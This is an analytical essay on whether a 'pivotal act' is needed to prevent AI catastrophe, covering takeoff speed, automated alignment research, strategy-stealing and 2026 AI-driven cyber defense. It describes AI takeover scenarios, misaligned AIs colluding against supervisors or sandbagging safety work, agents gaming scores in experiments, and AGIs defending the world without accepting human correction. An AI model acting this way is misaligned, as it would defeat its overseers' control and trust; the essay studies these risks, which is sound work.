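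Christiano objected to Kokotajlo that a project which refused to trade in order to keep its secrets would fall behind those that traded, because it would need chips, energy and other people's inventions. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the booming economy to fund a secret project, and another participant pointed out that a company can sell access to an AI without revealing how it works. Leaks may not speed up along with research, since human spies and gossip move at human speed. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive strategic advantage is plausible. He guesses that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one.

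### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The calculation assumes a speed-up, so the size of that speed-up is the most important thing to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two things that people often confuse under that name. A feedback loop exists whenever today's output becomes tomorrow's input, and AI has long had such loops. A self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer. It requires that AI systems alone can speed up progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

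Automating all AI research would not guarantee a fast takeoff. Suppose AI does all the work on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software quality lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research. If the first doubling takes four months and each one needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes three months and the third a little over two. The whole series would finish within 16 months unless something else stopped it. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes six months and the third nine, so progress slows even though no human is involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives conditions of this kind from elasticities, which measure how much an output changes when an input does.

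Research output probably grows more slowly than the number of researchers. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for them.

Anthropic's report that its engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024 is evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't mean research is eight times faster. Suppose writing code once took 40 days of a 100-day project. Doing it eight times as fast cuts those 40 days to five, so the project takes 65 days and the research is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a project that spent 20 of its 100 days waiting for experiments could go at most five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to cut the waiting time too, perhaps by choosing experiments so well that it needed far fewer.

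The rising length of tasks that models can complete doesn't settle the question either. Doubling every four months is very fast, but growth at a constant rate doesn't show that AI is speeding up research further. Public figures like these fit the modest speed-up Christiano describes, but they don't show whether a larger one will follow when AI can run whole projects.

### From research to power

Even a large research lead does not immediately give a developer power over its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence about a year after AGI. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage by accelerating every field of science and technology.

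Christiano was already sceptical of this idea in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Using Bostrom's example of a team with a billion-dollar budget, he argued that even if AI made the team 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, the team would be smaller than the world's militaries, and war also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to be conquered by it. But if research ability suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, he thought a firm with 0.01 per cent of the world's wealth could end up with 90 per cent, though this would be less likely if people saw it coming.

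Historical examples offer some support to both sides. One reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to these victories, and Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. Readers also argued over 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One thought it might have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that American bombers would have had to get past its air defences. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group could hardly have done the same.

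Factories pose a further problem, because research can speed up much more than construction. Suppose a decisive weapon takes 40 months of ordinary research and two years to manufacture. A leader working at ten times the normal speed has the design after four months and the weapon after 28. A rival that reaches the same speed at month four has the design at month eight and the weapon at month 32. The leader gained the equivalent of 40 months of ordinary research on its rival, but holds the weapon alone for only four months. It would do better with an attack that needs no factory, such as breaking into the rival's computers, or with molecular machines that build themselves, if anyone can make them.

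Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that the hard power needed to restrict computers worldwide would also let a laboratory impose any order it liked, so existing states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond. He accepts that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and in less and less time as progress accelerates, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight its government if it can gain control of it through AI-aided lobbying, activism and some trickery.

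### Four combinations

Whether anyone can, or needs to, carry out a pivotal act depends on both takeoff speed and lead time. The table assumes that the leader's AI is aligned and that one actor would have to stop the others against their will.

| Takeoff | Lead | Is the act possible? | Is it needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Yes, if research turns into power quickly | Probably, though the leader has time to try other measures first |
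| Fast | Small | Only if the takeoff ends before rivals begin theirs | Yes, if nobody has already restrained the rivals |
| Slow | Large | Perhaps for a major state, hardly for a company | Less likely, because politics and defenses have years to work |
| Slow | Small | No | Only if politics and defenses fail |

A four-month lead would be ample if takeoff lasted three weeks, but if it lasted a year, rivals would be well into their own takeoffs before the leader had finished. A fast takeoff helps the leader act before rivals catch up, but it also leaves less time to make its AI safe, and a rival close behind gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Alignment is therefore hardest to get right when takeoff is fast enough for a small lead to suffice.

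A slow takeoff may make the act impossible and unnecessary, which is roughly what Christiano expects. Nobody could dominate the others, but people would have years to study failures, strengthen defenses and bargain, with increasingly capable AI to help them. How reassuring this is depends partly on what counts as success. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says MIRI would count the outcome as a success only if nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he wants to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built them. A world of many competing developers might meet his standard, but it could hardly meet MIRI's.

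The bad case is a slow takeoff with small leads in which those other measures fail. A dozen developers reach dangerous abilities within months of one another, and none can compel the rest. Governments fail to agree on limits or to enforce them, and defenses lag behind the newest systems. Eventually one developer runs an AI that can kill everyone, perhaps long after the others have learned to control theirs. In this case a pivotal act would be necessary, but nobody could carry one out, however well aligned their own AI was.

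## Whether many partial reductions of risk can replace one act

If a dozen developers reach dangerous abilities at the same time and none can compel the rest, people will have to rely on measures that each remove only part of the danger. According to premise 3, that will not be enough, because stopping rivals takes one very large action. Christiano rejected this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the risks of unaligned AI, and using up the free energy (insecure computers, idle resources) that an unaligned AI could use to grow. No single step would have to be pivotal. He also thinks the search for single decisive acts gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should do.

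The three channels act on different parts of the danger. For a rival's AI to cause a catastrophe, somebody must run a strong enough system, the system must be misaligned, and it must succeed. Demonstrations can make the first less likely by persuading governments or developers to hold back. Alignment research lowers the chance of misalignment, and using up free energy lowers the chance of success. If, for illustration, each of these chances fell by a fifth every year, their product would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent of its previous value, so the danger would roughly halve each year although no single measure looks decisive. This assumes that the channels do not interfere with one another, which is optimistic, because a developer reassured by better alignment methods may run stronger systems sooner.

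### How fast the danger must fall

Let h₁ be the chance of catastrophe in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second year if the world survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The table starts at 10 per cent a year. All its inputs are invented, and it shows only how the arithmetic behaves.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Survival after ten years | Survival in the long run |
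|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | Tends to zero |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 51% | 36% |
| Falls by a quarter each year | 68% | 66% |
| Halves each year | 81% | 81% |
| 10% for two years, then an act that ends the danger | 81% | 81% |
| 10% for two years, then an act that ends the danger four times in five and otherwise causes a catastrophe | 65% | 65% |

Halving the danger every year is as good as a pivotal act that works perfectly but comes after two years. If the act goes wrong one time in five, it is slightly worse than cutting the danger by a quarter each year.

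Whether to attempt a risky act depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the world has survived two years with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in each. If the risk would now halve every year, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, the world would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the act, so an act is worth trying only if it fails less than one time in ten. If the risk would stay at 10 per cent a year forever, catastrophe would eventually be almost certain, so even an act that usually fails is better than waiting. This is why, as Kulveit noticed, people nearly certain of doom favor bold acts.

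A risk that falls every year can still make eventual catastrophe almost certain. If the yearly risk were 10 per cent divided by the number of the year (10 per cent in the first year, 5 in the second, 3.3 in the third), the chance of survival would be about 74 per cent after ten years but would still fall toward zero over the centuries. The world has a lasting chance of survival only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

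So a pessimist defending premise 3 must claim that the yearly risk will not fall fast enough. The risk might stay at 10 per cent for five years before it starts to halve, which cuts long-run survival from 81 per cent to 53. It might start at 50 per cent, in which case even halving it every year leaves only a 29 per cent chance of survival. (A perfect act after two years at 50 per cent would leave only 25 per cent, so a very high early risk counts against slow pivotal acts too.) Or the risk might fall at first and then stick at a level that no partial measure can lower. Yudkowsky's remarks about chips and rival laboratories give reasons to fear all three, but they do not establish how fast the risk would fall.

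### Using AI to make AI safer

Among the ways AI could reduce risk, alignment research has the most evidence so far. Christiano expects AI systems to propose ideas, find problems in them and suggest fixes, at first only in small ways. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this does not make the problem go away, since there is no guarantee that AIs will solve alignment if people cannot.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out the strategy in more detail in two 2025 essays. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argued that people should try extremely hard to use AI labor on the alignment problem. He named three "security factors" that AI labor could strengthen: progress in making new levels of capability safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back capabilities when necessary. The plan relies on a "sweet spot", a range in which AI is capable enough to improve these factors radically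 but not yet able to disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures. He was not sure that this range exists or would last long.

An AI in the sweet spot need not be passively safe, because monitoring and other precautions can keep it from taking over even if it would be dangerous without them. Carlsmith's plan therefore does not need a pivotal weak act. It needs developers to get enough useful work out of a contained system before they build one they can't contain.

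*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a talk at Anthropic, gives a simplified model of the race between capabilities and safety. A developer has a capability frontier, the strongest system it has built, and a safety range, the levels of capability it knows how to make safe. Alignment succeeds as long as the frontier stays below the top of the safety range. AI labor raises both, through one feedback loop for capabilities and another for safety, so the outcome depends on which loop runs faster.

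A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the second essay, worried that the capability loop might outpace the other loop no matter how hard people work on it. The reader gave much the same reason as Kosoy, that success is easier to measure in capability research, and added that developers can recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but a serious alignment failure may be permanent.

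Carlsmith's most serious worries in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concern the AIs themselves. People may fail to get an AI's best work out of it or to recognise good work when they see it. A misaligned AI could deliberately do worse work on safety than on other subjects. And an AI able to do the research might already be able to act dangerously on its own. Carlsmith nevertheless thought that people "have a real shot" if they put in the work and make time for it by restraining capabilities. Restraining capabilities requires rivals to hold back too.

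### Checking research that an AI has done

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people could not verify such an AI's work, whether it was a plan for a pivotal act or a contribution to alignment research. A weak chess player can confirm that a grandmaster's move is legal, but can only find out whether it is good by seeing who wins. Judging an alignment proposal the same way, by its outcome, could be fatal.

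Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. He also suggested having AIs check one another. He thinks training can select for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, whatever its incentives would otherwise be, while Yudkowsky expects capable AIs to cooperate against their human supervisors.

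They also disagree about whether AI will first become good at research or at manipulating people. On Christiano's reading, Yudkowsky expects any AI capable of a pivotal act to be so good at manipulation that debates between AIs would be pointless. Christiano thought that AI trained mainly for research would, if anything, be better at research than at manipulation. The evidence so far is slightly against him, since in 2026 AI could out-argue champion debaters but agents still failed at open-ended research. But AI's advantage in debate came from the length and speed of its arguments, which debate rules could limit.

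Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), safety researchers at UK AISI, have since given the objection a more exact form that does not depend on hostile AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they call a task crisp if experts can readily agree whether it was done correctly, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and alignment research has many of them.

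Safety researchers must decide what an experiment on a safe model implies about a dangerous one, and they must combine evidence from different tests. Suppose three tests would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If all three miss the same models, the chance is 20 per cent. A team that wrongly assumes independence will be far too confident, even if it reports every test correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because the agents share training data and parameters and could produce more studies than people can compare.

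Training may also hide mistakes. If it reinforces what human reviewers approve of, it removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents might make strange errors that a human researcher probably wouldn't, such as giving a test for deceptive behavior a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

In other sciences, experiments eventually expose bad judgments, as they did with the ether that was supposed to carry light. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, though they think neither is ready. One is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to break hard judgments into parts that people can check. Christiano may still be right that most research is easier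 to check than to do, but the exceptions include the judgment on which the whole plan depends, whether the next system is safe.

### What automated researchers can do

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested opposite ends of this range. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used problems that a computer can score. The researchers picked ten common failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests, and assigned teams of agents to train each one out of a small open model.

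Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a second AI had approved the code, the copy trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The copies repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

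The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to the maximum score a model closed, so a model that went from 40 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100 had closed half the gap. They used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so that neglecting one test sharply lowered the overall score. For example, closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps gives 43 per cent, while an ordinary average would give 63. They rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

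The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for giving in to users) and 96 per cent (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring). They also improved behavior on tests the agents had never seen and in larger models, some from a different developer.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The agents mostly refined published methods, though, and 98 per cent of their attempts on giving in to users used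 the same known technique.

In the trial closest to Carlsmith's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's released version, with full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. A weaker model can therefore help to align a stronger one, at least when the difference in capability is small. Here it was two points on Epoch AI's index, far less than a jump to superintelligence.

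A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that the monitor caught most cases, since the model still tends to reveal its misconduct in its written reasoning, though future models might not. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures have no test yet, and that others may show up only over days of work, which would make each experiment much slower. Nobody checked whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks.

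In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let AI agents decide what a good answer would look like. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model has seen. For each question, agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

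They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments, and never started over. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that repeated one of the tasks, overspent early, but its research had much the same faults.

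These results give some support to Christiano's claim about checking. The AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, developers could train on that difference. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had good judgment or rejected everything.

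Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, the two experiments are consistent with each other. In mid-2026, agents could improve a metric that someone else had chosen, but they could not yet be trusted to decide which metric mattered. Alignment research requires both abilities, so AI was probably reducing the risk from known failures faster than the risk from unknown ones.

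### Rivals who do not use the results

A better alignment method lowers the danger from a rival only if the rival uses it. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found are cheap, need little data and didn't reduce the abilities measured, so a rival would give up little by adopting them. Anthropic has published the system that found them. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released a similar agent that reduces failures such as political bias. Even a careless company has commercial reasons to want a model that doesn't lie to customers or obey instructions hidden in a web page.

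Those reasons do not apply to an AI that hides its aims until it can take over, because no customer would notice them. Wide adoption of one method also means that developers share its hidden flaws.

Some rivals will not adopt the methods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, or nearly 10 per cent together. If four adopt a perfect method, the yearly chance drops to 2 per cent. But if it stays there, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 82 per cent over ten years and 36 per cent over fifty. As costs fall, there will also be more developers who do not adopt the methods.

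This case supports premise 3 most strongly, because alignment research cannot lower the danger from a developer who ignores it. Christiano's other two channels do not need that developer's cooperation. A government that has seen a convincing demonstration can compel a company within its borders, and well-defended computers are hard for a rival's AI to seize whether or not the rival takes precautions.

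## Late takeover in a world with aligned AI

A developer who ignores alignment research could still build a misaligned AI after everybody else has learned to control theirs. By then, aligned AIs might run much of the economy and guard its computers, factories and laboratories. If such an AI could usually take over anyway, every careless developer would add to a risk that recurs each year, and somebody would eventually have to stop them all. If it would usually lose, people could treat careless developers much like criminal gangs, as a danger they must keep fighting but can survive.

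### Free energy

Christiano borrowed the term "free energy" from physics to describe opportunities that nobody has taken yet and that an unaligned AI could use to grow. The standard example is computers with unpatched security flaws. Idle chips, mispriced assets and people who will run errands for an anonymous employer would also count. A strong AI that escaped into an unprepared world could quickly multiply its resources by exploiting these opportunities.

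Christiano thinks human-level AI will probably arrive too late to take over, because he expects the world to already contain plenty of AI that is almost as good. If someone then sent a system to seize every computer on the internet, much dumber AIs would already have seized the easy ones. The new system would be one powerful system among many, with little room to grow.

Using up free energy, as *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* proposes, does not depend on a reckless developer's cooperation, because legitimate actors can take the opportunities. A security team that repairs a flaw uses up the opportunity as thoroughly as a criminal who exploits it, and an automated trader that corrects a wrong price leaves less profit for the next one.

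Security flaws don't simply run out, because new programs bring new ones. An economy that runs on AI also contains things worth stealing that today's economy lacks. If robots ran the power stations and chip factories, an AI that gained control of them could manage without people much sooner. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano said that unless people were really careful, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that mattered. Such a world might have much better defenses than ours, but a breach would do far more damage.

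### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 Christiano stated the hopeful picture as an explicit assumption and named it after an argument from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, as if moving second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

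Christiano applied the idea to a hypothetical world in which a misaligned AI controls one per cent of resources, while people, helped by aligned AIs, control the other 99. Following the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, he divided the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry the AI and each group can expect about one per cent of the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI might use, a group with equal resources has a similar one that gains about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it.

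People don't have to invent these strategies themselves, since an aligned AI could search for them just as the misaligned one could. People could also do better than copying the misaligned AI's strategies, because ninety-nine groups acting together could refuse to trade with the newcomer or take away its computers.

An expected share of one per cent could mean that the AI ends up with a hundredth of everything, which people could live with, or that it has a one per cent chance of ending up with everything. In the second case, if a new misaligned AI with the same chance appeared every year, the probability that one of them would take over within a century would be 63 per cent.

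Christiano did not claim that the assumption always holds, and he listed ways it can fail. The most obvious is that people may have no aligned AI as capable as the newcomer. Another is human fragility. An AI could threaten to poison the air, and people have no equivalent threat because the AI doesn't breathe.

People also tend to care more about the next few years than about the distant future, so they spend money that an AI would invest. Christiano thought they would lose part of the future once because of this, but would not keep losing ground. If only a fifth of human wealth belonged to people who planned as far ahead as the AI, those people would still start with almost 20 times the AI's wealth. The AI could then expect about five per cent of the distant future instead of one.

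A critic raised a harder problem with obedient AIs, which act only on plans their users understand and approve. If the best way to gain influence is too subtle for users to follow, a misaligned AI can use it but an obedient one cannot. The critic concluded that nobody should assume by default that copying will succeed until someone has described how people and obedient AIs would do it.

### When attacking is easier than defending

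Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is about technologies for which copying a strategy would do the copier no good. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want mass destruction.

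Bostrom's best-known example is an imagined history in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations can produce. If one person in a million wanted to set off such an explosion, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent would still miss eight. It would make little difference if the rest of humanity owned all the wealth and nearly all the weapons.

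Bostrom did not claim to have proved that a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If one does, he proposes far more intrusive policing and much stronger global governance, which come close to what a pivotal act would impose.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, was pessimistic for reasons more specific to AI. He concluded that only extreme measures may be enough. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, friendly AGIs could defend the world on their own authority without accepting human correction, or people could build a massive defense system after an AGI disaster. He thought some of this might be technically possible but that people were unlikely to do it, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them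 aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

The second of these measures answers the objection about obedience, but people would have to give up the power to correct their own AI so that it could keep up with one that obeys nobody. Many alignment researchers want to keep that power more than any other safeguard. The last measure assumes that people survive the disaster that persuades them to act.

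A rogue AI may also attack while humanity still has the upper hand, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists reasons why. An AI that expects its developers to delete it has little to lose by attacking, even if it will probably fail. It might want something much smaller than world domination, or it might overestimate its chances. Most such attacks would fail, and each failure would warn people. Such attacks are most dangerous where a weak attacker can do enormous damage.

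### Intrusion, infection and competition

How well these ideas hold up depends on what the newcomer tries. If it tries to break into computers, both sides can search the same software for flaws, but the defenders have some advantages. They own the source code, they can test a program before release, and one repair protects every machine that installs it. If aligned AIs do most of the searching, they can use up this kind of free energy by fixing flaws faster than a poorer newcomer can exploit them.

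The attacker's advantage is that one opening may be enough. If each of a company's 1,000 computers has one chance in a thousand of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is 63 per cent. Good defenses therefore have several layers, so that an attacker who breaks into one computer doesn't control the rest. On balance, this case favors the strategy-stealing view, as long as owners install security patches promptly.

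The case of an engineered pathogen supports Bostrom's view. Making one might take only a small laboratory, stolen materials and a few deceived helpers, so the newcomer's one per cent of the world's resources could be ample. Releasing a second pathogen would not help the victims, so the defenders would have to stop the disease by other means, and their success would depend on how contagious it was. If each patient infects three others, measures that prevent 70 per cent of infections reduce that number to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If each patient infects ten, the same measures reduce it only to three, and one case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. The defenders therefore need protection strong enough for the worst pathogen an AI could design before any pathogen is released.

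Strategy-stealing looks strongest in slow economic competition. A newcomer that started with one per cent of the world's wealth and grew by 30 per cent a year, while everybody else grew by 20 per cent, would need about 57 years to own half. If everybody else grew by only 10 per cent, it would need about 27 years. It would have to keep its advantage for decades while others could see it coming and tax it, prosecute it or copy whatever made it grow.

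In the interview with Filan, Christiano described how people could still lose through ordinary economic life. He imagined 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability that do almost all the work and want something else. People would become like a rich man who gives his subordinates orders and finds that nothing happens. He expected no great battle by default, only people with "less and less idea what's going on". People could hardly take the work away from the AIs, since there would be nobody else to do it, and the AIs could resist. But the AIs running the economy in this story are misaligned, so strategy-stealing fails at the first step. The story is therefore not evidence that a latecomer could beat an economy run by aligned AIs.

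### Whether defense can keep pace

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up the pathogen case in July 2025 in a response to "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues had published that April. In its bad ending, an AI releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objected that in the story the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argued that a world able to build such weapons could also clean indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, test it continuously for unknown pathogens, and develop treatments quickly.

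He made the same argument about hacking and persuasion. AI could help programmers remove nearly all the exploitable flaws from important software, and people could have their own AIs to warn them about manipulation. If defense works, it works better when many people have strong tools, so he doubted that the world's best hope is for one well-meaning leader to get far ahead.

Buterin's argument fits a late newcomer better than it fits "AI 2027", the story he was criticising. In that story, the AI that releases the pathogens already has enormous influence over the economy and governments, so it could interfere with the filters and sensors too. Against a newcomer, people could rely on their own filters and sensors, but only if they had already installed them. Fitting filters in the world's schools, hospitals and offices would take years, and a fast pathogen could cross the world in weeks. Buterin's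 defense is technically plausible, but it is much less certain that people would pay for it before they had seen an attack.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for resilience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions change slowly. They think the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will be used to sell shoes or steal a password, but mail servers and browsers can catch fraud no matter who wrote the email.

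They oppose strategies that depend on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think such strategies are hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer measures that help whatever the danger turns out to be, such as better computer security and public health protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not cover every late takeover, because they doubt that AI will escape human control in the way the argument about rivals assumes. The slow adoption that reassures them could also hurt defenders if hospitals and water companies take years to adopt new tools while a single attacker needs only days.

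### Cyber defense in 2026

Computer security offers the closest thing to a real test of whether a head start helps defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

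Access widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June. In August Anthropic made the successor model, Mythos 5, available for scanning customers' code and promised $35 million for open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) noted that these customers received the model's findings but could not use the model directly.

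Outsiders can follow repairs best in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The security site Openwall (2026) saved the first figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gave newer ones in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
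| Reported flaws with a released repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share repaired doubled in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for repair rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers were releasing about three repairs. Some of the waiting reports need no repair, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. But outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and only 1,862 of those had reached the maintainers. Anthropic says human review is the rate-limiting step. Released repairs also protect users only after they install them.

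In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, called the results "a staggering failure" and counted only 217 repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that number. In KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Patrick Cornelißen traced the difference between 217 and 629 repairs to the way each side counts. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied.

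Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, judged that 19 of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanner described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine. Companies repairing their own code faced fewer obstacles. Anthropic reported that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. IBM and Red Hat found and repaired more than 400 in widely used Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), though users outside their programme must wait until a repair is released publicly. Aligned AI may protect large, well-run organisations years before it protects a volunteer project or a small hospital.

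The scale of the repair work is new. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Researchers had catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws during the year, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed only about 200 of them as known targets of attack. Garrity found that attackers had used two of the 442 catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic.

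These low numbers suggest that defenders who fix the right few hundred flaws first can prevent much of the harm. We can infer less from them about an AI that could exploit thousands of flaws at once. Attackers can also be quick. In early November they were already using a newly disclosed flaw that let anyone with a long enough password into certain accounts on some Linux systems, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix it. In one case, an AI appeared to have written part of the intruders' code.

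Defenders can depend less on this race by removing code that strangers can reach. Anthropic found that OpenSSH, a program for remote access, exposed 4,500 lines of experimental code to people who had not logged in. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, OpenSSH's developers responded with a version in which strangers could no longer reach about a fifth of the code. That protects against every flaw in that fifth, including those nobody has found.

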